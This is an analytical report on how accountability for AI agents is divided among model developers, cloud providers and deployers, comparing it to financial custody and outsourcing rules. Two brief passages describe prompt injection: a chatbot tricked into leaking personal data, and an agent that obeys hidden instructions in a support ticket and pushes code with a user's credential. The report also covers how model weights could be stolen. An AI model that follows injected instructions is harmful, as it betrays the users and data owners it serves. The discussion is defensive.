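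| L2 | Approve the agent's plans | Document drafting | Application developer |
| L3 | Watch while the agent works within limits | Automated testing | Application developer |
| L4 | Handle exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agent platform provider |
| L5 | Review results afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agent platform provider |

At L4 and L5, the deployer is still accountable for the agent's boundaries, the rules on when to call a person, and people's ability to intervene. CoSAI's reasoning is plausible. Much depends on how well the developer has built the approval step when a person approves each plan, whereas the platform's ability to enforce limits matters more when nobody does.

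The deployer usually chooses the agent's level of autonomy. If a bank clerk approved every refund, the refund agent would be at L2, and the application developer would be accountable for its behaviour. If the bank then let the agent pay refunds alone and asked the clerk to handle only exceptions, the agent would move to L4. The cloud company that supplies the agent platform would then share accountability because its customer had removed a safeguard. The cloud company would want a right to refuse this change, or at least to set conditions on it. CoSAI recommends contract clauses on accountability at L5, so its recommendation would not cover the refund agent at L4.

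### The chatbot that exposes personal data

CoSAI's main example is a customer-service chatbot connected to a database of personal information. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's guardrails and make it reveal other people's data. CoSAI assigns some of the responsibility to each of four parties.

The model developer is responsible for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud company is responsible for infrastructure protections, such as the separation between customers that keeps an attack from spreading. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails, input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The deployer is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and preparing a response to incidents.

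A shared-responsibility table is useful for organising repairs after a prompt injection attack, because each company knows which of its own controls to inspect. It is less helpful for deciding who was at fault. Anthropic, for example, trains its models to recognise injection, monitors traffic for attacks and hires outside testers, but says that even together these measures don't guarantee protection. A model developer would therefore be accountable for a weakness it can reduce but not remove.

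The duties of the deployer and the application developer also depend on each other. Suppose the deployer never decided which records the chatbot needed, and the developer, without asking, connected it to the whole database to get it working. Under CoSAI's division, both have failed in their duties, but a court or an arbitrator would still have to weigh the two failures.

Who is accountable can also depend on the route of the attack, because another CoSAI table divides accountability by type of prompt. Text that a user types is the customer's responsibility under all three kinds of cloud service. For documents that the software retrieves and adds to the prompt, the customer is accountable on rented machines, the application developer is accountable in finished software, and accountability is "shared" on a platform. If the attacker had hidden the instructions in a retrieved document and the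 chatbot ran on a platform, this sharing would contradict CoSAI's rule of one accountable party. CoSAI uses the same kind of case to illustrate that rule.

### Problems with one accountable party

The same thing happens at L4 and L5, where the application developer and the agent platform provider have "shared accountability" for the agent's behaviour. CoSAI could avoid this by dividing behaviour into smaller components. The framework's text on L4 and L5 doesn't do this, but CoSAI's announcement of the framework does, using the example of an agent that negotiates contracts with suppliers (CoSAI, 2026). The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the application developer for the limits on what the agent can agree to, and the deployer for the business rules behind those limits.

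A list of the evidence that each party should keep names two accountable parties for each of the information, application and platform layers. In the information and platform layers, this is consistent because different parties can be accountable for different components. In the platform layer, for example, the cloud company is accountable for the machines and the model developer for the model's safety systems. But the entry for the application layer conflicts with the detailed table for that layer. The list names the agent platform provider as an accountable party, while the table makes the application developer accountable for all four components and gives the agent platform provider only a supporting role.

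A more basic fault is that the summary table's labels conflict under CoSAI's own definitions. CoSAI defines "customer-owned" as full accountability for the customer, with no default controls from the provider, and "provider-managed" as a part that the provider owns and operates. Yet the provider's entry is "provider-managed" in all twenty combinations of layer and service, including seven that CoSAI also marks as customer-owned. Those seven include all five layers for rented machines. Because the provider's entries are all the same, they don't show how its responsibility varies by layer or service.

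The appendix is more useful. For rented machines, it assigns the processors, storage and network to the provider, and the operating system, model-serving software, guardrails and monitoring to the customer. This split matches the ordinary cloud table. Some of the appendix's labels need careful reading. For application design, it lists the developer as accountable and the customer's organisation as responsible, which, read literally, would mean that the bank writes the program and its software supplier answers for it.

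These are faults in a first version, and CoSAI could correct most by editing. It is harder to settle who is accountable for an agent's behaviour because the frameworks disagree. CoSAI shifts accountability towards suppliers as the agent becomes more autonomous, whereas the CSA assigns it to the Agent Owner at every level and OpenAI leaves it with the deployer. TecnoAndroid describes a Microsoft table that also makes the customer responsible for an agent's actions under all three kinds of service.

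The two approaches can work together if they serve different purposes. A permanent owner gives people outside the arrangement one organisation to hold to account. Dividing responsibility by component then lets that owner see which supplier must fix what. CoSAI's rule is easier to defend for this second purpose, because the bank could be accountable to an account holder for a false refund while the platform provider was accountable to the bank for a permission check that didn't work.

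### Whose account the agent uses

An agent's identity is the account or credential with which it acts. In CoSAI's table, the deployer is accountable for identity and access management in general, and the cloud provider is responsible for doing the work. Under OpenAI's division, by contrast, a platform that stores credentials must protect them and enforce the access they give, while the deployer must limit, configure and check that access. TecnoAndroid compared guidance from Microsoft, the CSA, CoSAI, AWS and Anthropic, and found that only two of the five assign ownership of an agent's identity, and those two divide it differently.

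In its example, a programmer's agent reads a support ticket through an MCP server, a connector that links agents to other companies' software. The ticket contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, using the programmer's credential to send a change to GitHub, a website that stores code. The operator of the harness can see the instructions, but the connector receives a valid credential, and GitHub sees what looks like the programmer submitting code. Each company could show that its own layer worked as intended.

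According to SiliconANGLE, cloud computing divided responsibility by layer of infrastructure, while agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. In TecnoAndroid's example, only the credential passes through all three companies, so it makes sense for one party to control its scope, expiry date and cancellation. That party would usually be the deployer, which knows what the task requires.

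Giving each agent its own identity helps, but doesn't always settle who acted. Microsoft offers separate identities for agents, but when an agent acts on a user's behalf, the system attributes risky activity to the user and doesn't apply the customer's access rules for the agent, according to TecnoAndroid.

In practice, many companies don't separate the identities. The CSA surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports the results. At 43% of organisations, agents use shared or generic accounts, and at 31% they act under a person's identity. Only 36% give an agent its own identity. Many organisations use more than one method. If the refund agent used an account that the bank's other programs also used, the ledger would record the payment but not which program had made it.

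### Whom companies hold responsible

The CSA also asked who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Respondents named security or IT at 28% of organisations, development or engineering at 25%, and business or product owners at 18%. Another 15% were unsure.

The survey is small. Even a random sample of 228 people would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the gap between 28% and 25% means little. The respondents all worked in IT or security, and business managers might have answered differently. Some may have answered hypothetically, since 15% said their organisations had no agents in production. All the reported answers are departments inside the deployer, so they don't measure how often companies blame a supplier.

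Two later, larger surveys had similar results, though companies that sell related products ran both. 1Password, which sells password and access software, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms. *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that these respondents also disagreed about who is accountable when an agent causes harm, and that 65% thought the person who is accountable is not the one who should be. Five percent said the agent itself was accountable.

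The other survey, Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), covered 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain. Gravitee, which sells agent management software, reports that fewer than one organisation in ten has a named person formally accountable for what its agents do. Agents at 40% of the organisations connect to other organisations' agents, but only 27% define who is accountable along a chain of agents.

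The person accountable for an agent also needs the authority to stop it. CoSAI requires that people be able to intervene immediately in any autonomous agent, and its sample plan allows about ten seconds to halt one after a safety violation. In Gravitee's survey, only 6% of organisations could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour.

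## Custody rules in finance and the safekeeping of model weights

Shared-responsibility tables assume that each company will try to do its part. Finance also has rules in case one party steals. These rules separate the person who decides what to do with an asset from the custodian, a firm that holds assets for their owner, keeps them apart from its own and must return them. Model weights seem to suit this treatment because they are valuable files often stored on another company's machines.

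### The Madoff fraud

Bernard Madoff's investment business in New York collapsed in December 2008. It was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. His clients received statements listing trades that never happened.

Coffee (2009), in *The Madoff Investment Securities Fraud*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, identified two basic failures of control. Madoff's firm cleared its own trades and held its clients' assets, so no outside custodian had records that could contradict its statements. Its auditor had three employees, including a secretary and a semi-retired 80-year-old partner living in Florida. US rules already required investment advisers to use a "qualified custodian", but any registered broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for itself and its customers, qualified. Madoff's firm was a registered broker-dealer, so it could be its own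 custodian.

An independent custodian makes this fraud harder by refusing some instructions. Coffee explains that if the manager of a mutual fund orders the custodian to sell 1,000 shares, the custodian sells them but does not give the manager the money. The manager therefore can't use one investor's savings to pay another. US mutual funds have had to follow custody rules since 1940, and Coffee knew of none that had turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. Custodians may not be the only reason, since he also lists registered auditors and independent boards as differences between mutual funds and firms like Madoff's.

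The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment advisers, needed outside records as much as the clients did. The SEC's (2009) review of its own failures found that examiners never obtained independent trading data to check the volumes on Madoff's statements. Madoff had given investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, an independent clearing agency. According to the inspector general's report, as quoted by Benefits Canada, a check there would have exposed the fraud immediately.

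A custodian can also take part in a fraud. Coffee describes a scheme run by Martin Armstrong in which the broker-dealer that handled his accounts pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Investors lost more than $700 million, but the broker-dealer was solvent and paid about $569 million in restitution.

An honest custodian may not help much either if it does whatever the adviser says. In *Custody Rule Modernization*, Brennan and Stolkin (2025) argue that custodians move assets on advisers' instructions and that thefts usually come to light through audits. Both are lawyers at crypto investment firms and want advisers to have more freedom to do without custodians, but their objection still has force outside mutual funds. A custodian protects the client only if it refuses some of the adviser's instructions or reports to someone other than the adviser.

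### The US custody rule

Rule 206(4)-2, the US custody rule for investment advisers, dates from 1962. At first it required advisers only to keep clients' assets somewhere reasonably safe. Brennan and Stolkin recount that SEC examiners sometimes found stock certificates in office files, and in 2003 the SEC began to require advisers to keep clients' assets with a bank, broker-dealer or other qualified custodian. It tightened the rule again after the Madoff fraud, effective March 2010.

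Under the rule (SEC, 2011), an adviser has custody of clients' money or securities if it holds them or has "any authority to obtain possession of them". A power of attorney to withdraw money counts even if the adviser never uses it, and so does serving as trustee of a client's trust. An adviser also has custody if a related company holds the assets in connection with the adviser's services. Assets received by mistake don't count if the adviser returns them within three business days.

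An adviser with custody has four main duties:

1. It must keep the assets with a qualified custodian. This can be a bank with insured deposits, a registered broker-dealer, a registered futures broker, or a foreign financial institution that separates customers' assets from its own. The account must be in the client's name or contain only clients' assets.
2. If it opens the account for the client, it must promptly tell the client in writing who the custodian is and how the custodian holds the assets.
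3. It must have good reason to believe that the custodian sends the client a statement at least every quarter, showing all holdings and transactions.
4. It must have an independent accountant verify the assets once a year, on a date that the accountant chooses without warning and varies from year to year.

The custodian sends the statements directly to clients because an adviser who passed them on could alter them. Before 2010, advisers could send their own statements if they underwent surprise examinations. The SEC (2010) ended this option, despite objections that some clients wanted privacy from the custodian. It also decided that advisers have to find out whether clients receive the statements, for instance by getting a copy of what the custodian sent, and that seeing them available on the custodian's website isn't enough.

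The accountant must also report any material discrepancy to the SEC within one business day. If the accountant resigns or the adviser dismisses it, the accountant has four business days to notify the SEC and explain any problems with the examination that contributed to its departure, so an adviser can't replace an accountant who raises concerns without the SEC finding out.

The SEC received more than 1,300 letters about these changes, about 1,100 of them form letters or close copies from smaller advisers. Most commenters asked it to relax the rules for advisers who have custody only because they can deduct their own fees from clients' accounts. The final rule generally exempts these advisers from the surprise examination.

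US law still allows an adviser or a related company to act as custodian, but adds further checks. The accountant must be registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Each year an accountant must also report on whether the custodian's controls work, and verify that the assets match the records of an unrelated custodian. An adviser that uses a related custodian can sometimes avoid the surprise examination, but only if the two firms operate independently. Among other conditions, the adviser's staff can't have access to the assets or share premises or supervisors with the custodian's staff.

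### The EU depositary

European Union law goes further and forbids a fund's manager from acting as the fund's depositary, the EU term for a custodian that also oversees the manager. The UCITS directive covers investment funds for the general public, and the Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive (AIFMD) covers most others, such as hedge funds and private equity funds. Both require each fund to have a single depositary, usually a bank, with three kinds of duty.

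The depositary's safekeeping duty depends on the asset. It holds shares and bonds in separate accounts so that anyone can identify them as the fund's. For assets that can't be held in an account, such as an office building, it verifies that the fund owns them and keeps a record. The depositary must also monitor the fund's cash, including whether investors' payments arrive and whether the money goes into the right accounts.

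The depositary's third duty is oversight. It checks that the manager values the fund's units properly and that payment for assets arrives on time. It carries out the manager's instructions unless they conflict with the law or the fund's own rules, in which case it has a legal duty to refuse. Because of that duty, the depositary rule answers Brennan and Stolkin's objection better than the US rule for advisers does.

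If a depositary loses shares it held in custody, it must return identical shares or their value without undue delay, even if nobody can prove it was careless. It is exempt only if it proves that an external event beyond its reasonable control caused the loss and that reasonable efforts could not have prevented the consequences. A war might qualify, but a theft by the depositary's own employee would not. For other failures, such as poor monitoring of cash, the depositary is liable only if it failed negligently or intentionally.

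Depositaries often delegate safekeeping to other banks, especially for foreign shares, but they can't delegate cash monitoring or oversight. The Madoff fraud showed why the terms of delegation matter, because the depositaries of some European funds had let Madoff's firm hold the assets. Under both directives, the depositary normally remains liable for assets its delegate loses.

The directives differ on whether a depositary can transfer its liability for lost instruments by contract. The AIFMD allows a transfer to the depositary's delegate if there is an objective reason and the depositary's contract with the fund or manager permits it. The delegate must also accept the liability in writing, in terms that let the fund or manager claim against it. The UCITS directive allows no such transfer and voids any contract term that excludes or limits the depositary's liability. UCITS funds are open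 to retail investors, who usually can't judge a delegate's promise to cover losses, though a hedge fund's professional investors may be able to.

### The US rules in 2026

In 2023 the SEC proposed a much wider safeguarding rule that would have covered nearly all client assets. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Custody Rule Overhaul* explains that advisers would have had to place even property deeds and the private keys to crypto assets with qualified custodians. An adviser's authority to trade on a client's behalf would also have counted as custody. The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with thirteen others. The law firm Proskauer noted that any new rule would require a new proposal and public comment.

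The new proposal, issued on 1 October 2026, goes in the opposite direction on crypto assets. In its announcement, carried in Newsfile's *SEC Press Digest* (2026), the SEC presents it as a way to remove barriers to crypto investment. Advisers could hold some crypto assets themselves if no qualified custodian would take them. A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposes Crypto Asset Custody Framework For Investment Advisers And Regulated Funds* (2026) adds that an adviser could not justify this by citing a custodian's high price, and would have to check again every quarter whether a qualified custodian would take the assets.

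The proposal would also drop the requirement for PCAOB-registered accountants. According to Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Custody Rule Modernizations For Investment Advisers And Investment Companies* (2026), the SEC's reason is that the PCAOB's inspections focus on audits of listed companies and do not cover work done only for the custody rule. This doesn't fully answer Coffee, who also valued registration because it lets investors confirm that an auditor exists. The managers of Bayou, a hedge fund group that collapsed in 2005, had invented the firm that supposedly audited them.

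The SEC's proposed changes to its custody rules are open for comment until 7 December 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds*. Legal 500's *SEC Proposes to Modernize Custody Rules, Including as to Crypto Assets* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal in mid-November, so Rule 206(4)-2 remained in force.

### Applying custody to model weights

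None of these rules covers model weights, which are neither money nor securities. The crypto proposal is still a useful precedent because it concerns assets that people control through secret digital keys. An adviser that held crypto assets itself would have to keep sole possession of the keys and store each client's assets at separate addresses. At least two designated people, one of them a manager, would have to authorise each transfer.

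| Custody rule in finance | Nearest equivalent for weights on a cloud |
|---|---|
| Separate accounts for clients' assets | Separation of tenants, so that one customer's software can't read another's files |
| Two people to authorise a transfer | Control of the decryption keys by more than one person or company |
| Refusal of improper instructions | Hardware-attested release, which gives a key only to a machine that proves what it is running |
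| Statements sent directly to the client | Access logs sent directly to the developer, which the cloud company's staff can't edit |
| Surprise examination and report on controls | Independent audit of the people, machines and software that can reach the weights |
| Return of the assets | Return or deletion of every copy when the contract ends |

Separating tenants is the easiest of these to carry over, because cloud companies already separate their customers. However, it protects a developer from other customers but not from the cloud company's own administrators. The developer can encrypt the stored weights so that administrators can't read them, but a machine usually has to decrypt them to run the model. In a conventional system, an administrator with full access could then copy them from memory.

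Attested release is meant to close this gap. The developer encrypts the weights before giving them to the cloud company, and a key management service holds the decryption key. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory even while the processor uses it. When the machine starts, the hardware produces a signed record of the loaded software. The record includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The key service compares the record with a list of approved software and releases the key only if they match. NHIMG's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Weights* explains that this prevents even an administrator with full control of the host machine from seeing the weights.

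The protection depends on who controls the key service and the list of approved software. If the cloud company controls both, it can approve a program that copies the weights, and the developer is relying on one company both to hold the weights and to decide who may have them. A developer that runs the key service itself avoids this, but its model can't start on a new machine while the service is down. Either way, the developer has to trust the hardware maker. Approved software can also have a flaw that leaks the weights, and the hardware would still correctly certify that software.

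Control of the key can also be divided. Brennan and Stolkin describe arrangements for crypto assets, such as requiring any two of three parties to approve a transfer. One dishonest party then can't steal the assets, and losing one key doesn't lock everyone out. For weights, the developer, the cloud company and an outside firm could each hold one part. The SEC's crypto proposal would not allow this version, since it would require that the adviser alone possess the keys. Divided control is also weaker for weights than for crypto assets, because the parties approve each crypto transfer separately, but a model may run for weeks once they have approved its decryption.

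A custodian's statement shows every transaction to the client, who has reason to object if something is wrong. The equivalent for model weights is a log of each time a person or program reads the files. An independent custodian would have given Madoff's clients a second set of statements to compare with his. If the cloud company produces the only log, a developer has no such second source. The developer could keep its own record of each key release and compare the two. For example, a log showing twelve machines reading the weights would need explaining if the developer had released keys to only eleven.

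It is less clear who should receive the logs on behalf of the public. In finance, the client owns the assets, the adviser decides what to do with them and the custodian holds them. A developer usually both owns its weights and decides what to do with them. It might prefer to keep an embarrassing discrepancy private, and the people whom a stolen model could harm are not clients in this arrangement, so they would need a regulator or an independent auditor to act for them. The duty to report discrepancies within one business day would be useful here.

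A matching hash proves that the original file of model weights is intact, but it doesn't show whether somebody has copied it. An auditor therefore has to test the controls, as accountants do for related custodians. The SEC's crypto proposal would accept only a Type 2 report, which tests whether controls worked over a period, and not a Type 1 report, which describes them on a single date. Weights need the longer test even more, because controls that work on the day of the audit don't show that nobody copied the file earlier.

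When a contract ends, a cloud company that returns the weights can still have copies, so it must also delete its working copies and backups. A certificate of deletion does not prove that it has done so. The developer is safer if every stored copy was encrypted and the developer controls the only key, because destroying that key makes those copies unreadable. Destroying the key does not affect any copy that someone made while the weights were decrypted.

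### Who guards the weights now

The shared-responsibility tables divide the work of securing weights, though mostly by implication. Under the AWS and Microsoft divisions, a developer that rents machines is the customer and its weights are part of the customer's data, so it must encrypt them and limit who can read them. CoSAI's appendix makes a similar division. For a platform such as Azure OpenAI, Manral's table makes the provider responsible for the model's security.

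Amazon's Bedrock comes closer to custody, because a developer such as Anthropic can't enter the accounts that hold its model there and has to rely on AWS's controls. But AWS also uses the weights to run the model for its own customers, whereas a UCITS depositary may not use the fund's shares for its own account. A cloud company that sells access to a model must use the weights, so a rule for it would have to limit how it uses them, for instance by allowing only approved software to load them.

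Google runs Gemini on its own cloud, so it is like an investment adviser that acts as its own custodian. The SEC allows this arrangement with extra checks, while the EU forbids it for funds. A strict EU-style separation would require Google to store Gemini with a competitor, which could create new risks. The American approach seems more practical for weights. Google could keep them, but an independent auditor would test its controls every year and report problems to someone outside the company.

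No regulator appears to have issued a custody standard for weights that resembles Rule 206(4)-2, though recent technical documents cover parts of the problem. The OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for the security of open-source software, published a format for signing models, in which the signer lists every file in a model with its hash and digitally signs the whole list. Users can then detect changes to the weights, but the signature doesn't keep the weights secret.

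Two Internet-Drafts, which are working documents rather than standards, go somewhat further. In one, Sharif proposes signed records that cover the training data as well as the weights. IETF's *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (September 2026) includes weights among the "sensitive model information" that may need stricter release rules than a model's ordinary output. It builds on hardware attestation and is meant to complement contracts and access controls. These documents could supply tools for a custody standard, which would also have to specify who must use them and what the holder owes if the weights leak.

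A contract could settle that last question by borrowing the EU rule and making the cloud company pay for stolen weights unless an unavoidable external event caused the theft. It could also follow the UCITS directive and keep the company liable even if it had stored the weights in another firm's data centre. Under the AIFMD's version, the cloud company could transfer that liability to the other firm, and the developer might have to claim against a data centre operator it had not chosen.

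### Why returning a stolen copy repairs nothing

A depositary that loses 1,000 of a fund's shares can restore the fund's holding by buying another 1,000. If someone steals a model's weights, the cloud company can give the developer a perfect copy at almost no cost, but this doesn't help because the developer still has the original. Nobody can restore the developer's ability to decide who else can run the model.

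A thief who has a model's weights can run it locally, as people do with the open-weight models that *Reclaiming “Open AI”* (2024) describes, so the developer can't refuse the thief's prompts or close an account. Cloud companies' checks on their customers might catch the thief, but only if the thief needs to rent machines. Even if the police seize the thief's computer, they can't show that it held the only copy.

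A thief can copy the keys to crypto assets, just as a thief can copy model weights, but the theft of keys is easier to contain and detect. An adviser that suspects a leak can make the stolen key useless by moving the assets to an address with a new key before the thief takes them. If the thief acts first, the public ledger shows that the assets have gone. Changing the encryption key for a set of weights has no effect on a copy that the thief has already decrypted, and no public ledger records that the copy exists.

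Money can compensate the developer for lost sales after a theft, but it does less for strangers whom the thief later harms with the model. It also does not take the model away from the thief, though the prospect of paying could make the cloud company more careful beforehand.

Custody rules for weights would therefore have to focus more on preventing and interrupting theft than on restitution. A useful equivalent of the depositary's cash monitoring would be a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, with an alarm for unusual traffic. If a model took up one terabyte and the limit were ten gigabytes an hour, a thief using that connection would need 100 hours to copy it, which would give the cloud company or the developer about four days to notice and cut the connection. The limit would protect only the file, because a model that never leaves its machines can still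 run an agent that does harm.

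## Outsourcing rules: delegating a task without shedding responsibility

Custody rules apply when another firm holds assets, while outsourcing rules apply when another firm does work for a bank, such as processing card payments or running its computers. Outsourcing rules are based on delegation, which means handing a task to another firm while remaining answerable for it. If a bank lets a software company's agent decide refunds, the software company becomes responsible for running the agent properly, but the bank remains accountable to customers whose refunds go wrong.

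The main American statement of this principle is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), issued by the three federal bank regulators: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It says that using a supplier does not "diminish or remove" a bank's duty to operate safely and obey the law. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under Article 28, a financial firm that relies on a technology supplier remains fully responsible for its own legal obligations.

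If outsourcing a task also transferred responsibility for it, a bank could escape a rule by paying an unregulated company to do the regulated work. Banks have tried to use the cloud companies' shared-responsibility model to divide accountability, but regulators are "having none of it", according to WatersTechnology's *Banks Forge Cloud Agreements to Split Accountability*. A bank and its cloud provider can agree on which of them installs security updates, but that agreement doesn't reduce the bank's obligations to its regulator.

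### Checks, contracts and exits

A bank can't answer for work it knows nothing about, so the rules cover the whole relationship with a supplier, from the first checks to the end of the contract.

| Stage | US guidance (2023) | DORA, Articles 28 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | Check the supplier's finances, experience, security, resilience and use of subcontractors | Check the supplier's suitability, any conflicts of interest and the risk of depending on it too heavily |
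| Audit | Consider a right to audit the supplier and its relevant subcontractors, or to receive independent reports | For critical or important functions, unrestricted access, inspection and audit by the firm and its regulator |
| Subcontractors | Consider requiring notice or consent, or banning particular subcontractors | The contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract a critical or important function, and on what conditions |
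| Incidents | Agree when and how the supplier reports security breaches | The supplier must help with an incident free of charge or at a price agreed in advance |
| Exit | Plan for an orderly move and the return or destruction of data | For critical or important functions, a tested exit plan and a transition period in which the supplier keeps working |

Under DORA, a function is critical or important if its failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. A large bank might reasonably decide that its refund agent does not meet this definition. The bank would then have to negotiate for audit rights that DORA would otherwise require.

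The American list is advisory, because supervisory guidance lacks the force of law. Some of its advice suits agents well. For example, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC warn banks against performance targets that encourage volume or speed without regard for accuracy. A bank that paid its supplier for each complaint closed would reward the supplier for an agent that paid every claim, valid or not.

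The bank can find it hard to tell which company it should audit. For Claude on Bedrock, that company is AWS, but on Microsoft's Foundry it is Anthropic, which operates the model there. If the bank had the right to audit only Microsoft, it could not inspect the company that processes its customers' complaints.

Article 29 of DORA deals with dependence on a single supplier. The hypothetical bank buys both its model access and its agent software from one cloud company. If the refunds counted as a critical function, the bank would have to weigh that dependence before signing, since one dispute could cut off both services.

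### How much a firm may delegate

Article 20 of the AIFMD further limits delegation by managers of EU hedge funds and similar funds. A manager must notify its regulator before a delegation takes effect, give objective reasons for it and show that it chose a capable delegate. It must also be able to monitor the work, give new instructions at any time and withdraw the task immediately when investors' interests require it. To withdraw a task from an AI agent, the manager would need stop authority.

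Delegation leaves the manager's liability to the fund and its investors unchanged. Article 20 also forbids a manager to delegate so much that it becomes a "letter-box entity", a shell that manages the fund in name only. Under the EU's detailed rules, a manager counts as a shell in any of these situations:

1. It no longer has the expertise and resources to supervise the delegated work.
2. It can no longer make decisions in key areas that belong to senior management.
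3. It has lost its contractual rights to question, inspect or instruct its delegates.
4. It delegates far more investment management than it does itself.

Most of these tests would be useful for a bank's refunds, although Article 20 does not apply to them. If the bank dismissed everyone who knew how to investigate a disputed fee, nobody could tell whether the agent's decisions were right. If only the supplier could change the refund limit, the bank would have lost control of a key decision.

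The fourth test works poorly for AI agents because it compares amounts of work. An agent might settle 99% of refunds while the bank sets the limits, checks a sample and handles the hard cases. By volume, almost any useful agent would look like excessive delegation. A supervisor would do better to ask who sets the limits and whether anyone at the bank can still judge the results.

### What the regulator faulted at Capital One

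The best-known penalty for poor oversight of a move to the cloud is the $80 million fine that the OCC imposed on the American bank Capital One in August 2020. The 2019 breach of the bank's data on AWS affected 106 million people, according to Associated Press' *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020). Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes the penalty as the OCC's first heavy fine against a bank over a data breach or over suspected violations of the agency's information security guidelines.

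The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that, around 2015, Capital One moved its computing to the cloud without first establishing an effective way to assess the risks. The bank then failed to put adequate controls on its network, guard properly against data loss or deal effectively with alerts. Its internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses and did not report clearly on those they found. When they raised certain concerns, the board failed to take effective action to hold managers accountable. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings. The order does not name AWS or describe the hack.

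The OCC (2020) also faulted the bank for correcting the problems too slowly, but credited it for how it notified customers and made repairs. The penalty, about 75 cents per person affected, went to the US Treasury. In a parallel order, the Federal Reserve gave the bank's board 90 days to submit a plan for better risk management, CIO Dive reported.

Every failure the OCC listed was in work that belonged to the bank, even though the data sat on another company's machines. The OCC also looked beyond the misconfigured firewall that let the hacker in, to the years of weak preparation and follow-up behind it. The order does not show that AWS was blameless, however, because the OCC's case concerned only the bank and ended in a settlement.

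After an incident, a deployer should therefore expect a regulator to ask what it did long beforehand. The bank would need to have assessed the refund agent's risks before launch, assigned someone to act on alerts about unusual refunds, and made sure auditors could test the agent's permissions. If the bank had left three weeks of such alerts unread, it could not defend itself by showing that the fraudsters had fooled the developer's model.

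The case also shows that regulators can penalize American banks for neglecting their suppliers, even though the outsourcing guidance is advisory. The OCC based the penalty on information security standards and on its power to punish "unsafe or unsound practices", neither of which depends on the outsourcing guidance.

### Naming a person

In the United States, a bank's board has ultimate responsibility for overseeing suppliers. The UK goes further and makes individual managers answerable. Under its senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, regulators must approve the people who hold certain senior jobs, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish that manager, but they must show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

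In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, used this approach in an outsourcing case. It fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's troubled move to a new computer system in 2018. A sister company had done much of the work as a supplier. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the outsourcing adequately.

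The same reasoning can apply to AI bought from a supplier. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, argues in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that the UK regime and APRA, Australia's banking regulator, both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. He would make the business leader who approved the agent accountable for its results, and the head of security responsible for its limits and the means of stopping it. For the refund agent, the business leader might be the head of retail banking.

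The reasonable-steps test, like a negligence rule for companies, makes it easier to defend punishing a manager for a model she can't inspect, which may otherwise seem unfair. She doesn't have to guarantee that the model never accepts a false complaint, but she should be able to show that she asked for tests, set a refund limit and acted on warnings.

### Regulators inspect the suppliers themselves

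A bank can send an auditor to a small software firm, but it is much harder for one bank to police a global cloud company, and thousands of banks can't each inspect the same data centres. Separate inspections also wouldn't show how many banks depend on the same service. In the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026), Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warns that a single failure can spread across the financial system. Regulators in the EU and the UK have therefore begun to oversee the most important suppliers directly.

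DORA lets the EU's financial supervisors designate critical technology providers and assign a lead overseer to each. They have designated 19, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The lead overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and make recommendations. A provider that refuses documents or an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a provider with annual turnover of $100 billion, the maximum would be about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million over six months.

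A provider may decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can then order financial firms to suspend or stop using the service. The toughest sanction against a provider is therefore an order to its customers, who will need working exit plans if a regulator issues one.

In the UK, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", which the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee. The first four designations, covering the relevant Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle companies, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

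The UK regulators can gather information, assess a provider's resilience and make and enforce rules for it, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* explains that providers must follow six fundamental rules. Tech Monitor adds that they must test their resilience and assess themselves regularly. During a major incident, they must keep the regulators and their financial customers informed.

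This oversight covers only the provider's systemic services to the financial sector, and banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers. The oversight is meant to keep important services running. If the refund agent paid 400 false claims while every machine worked normally, that would be a failure of one bank's controls and would hardly threaten the financial system.

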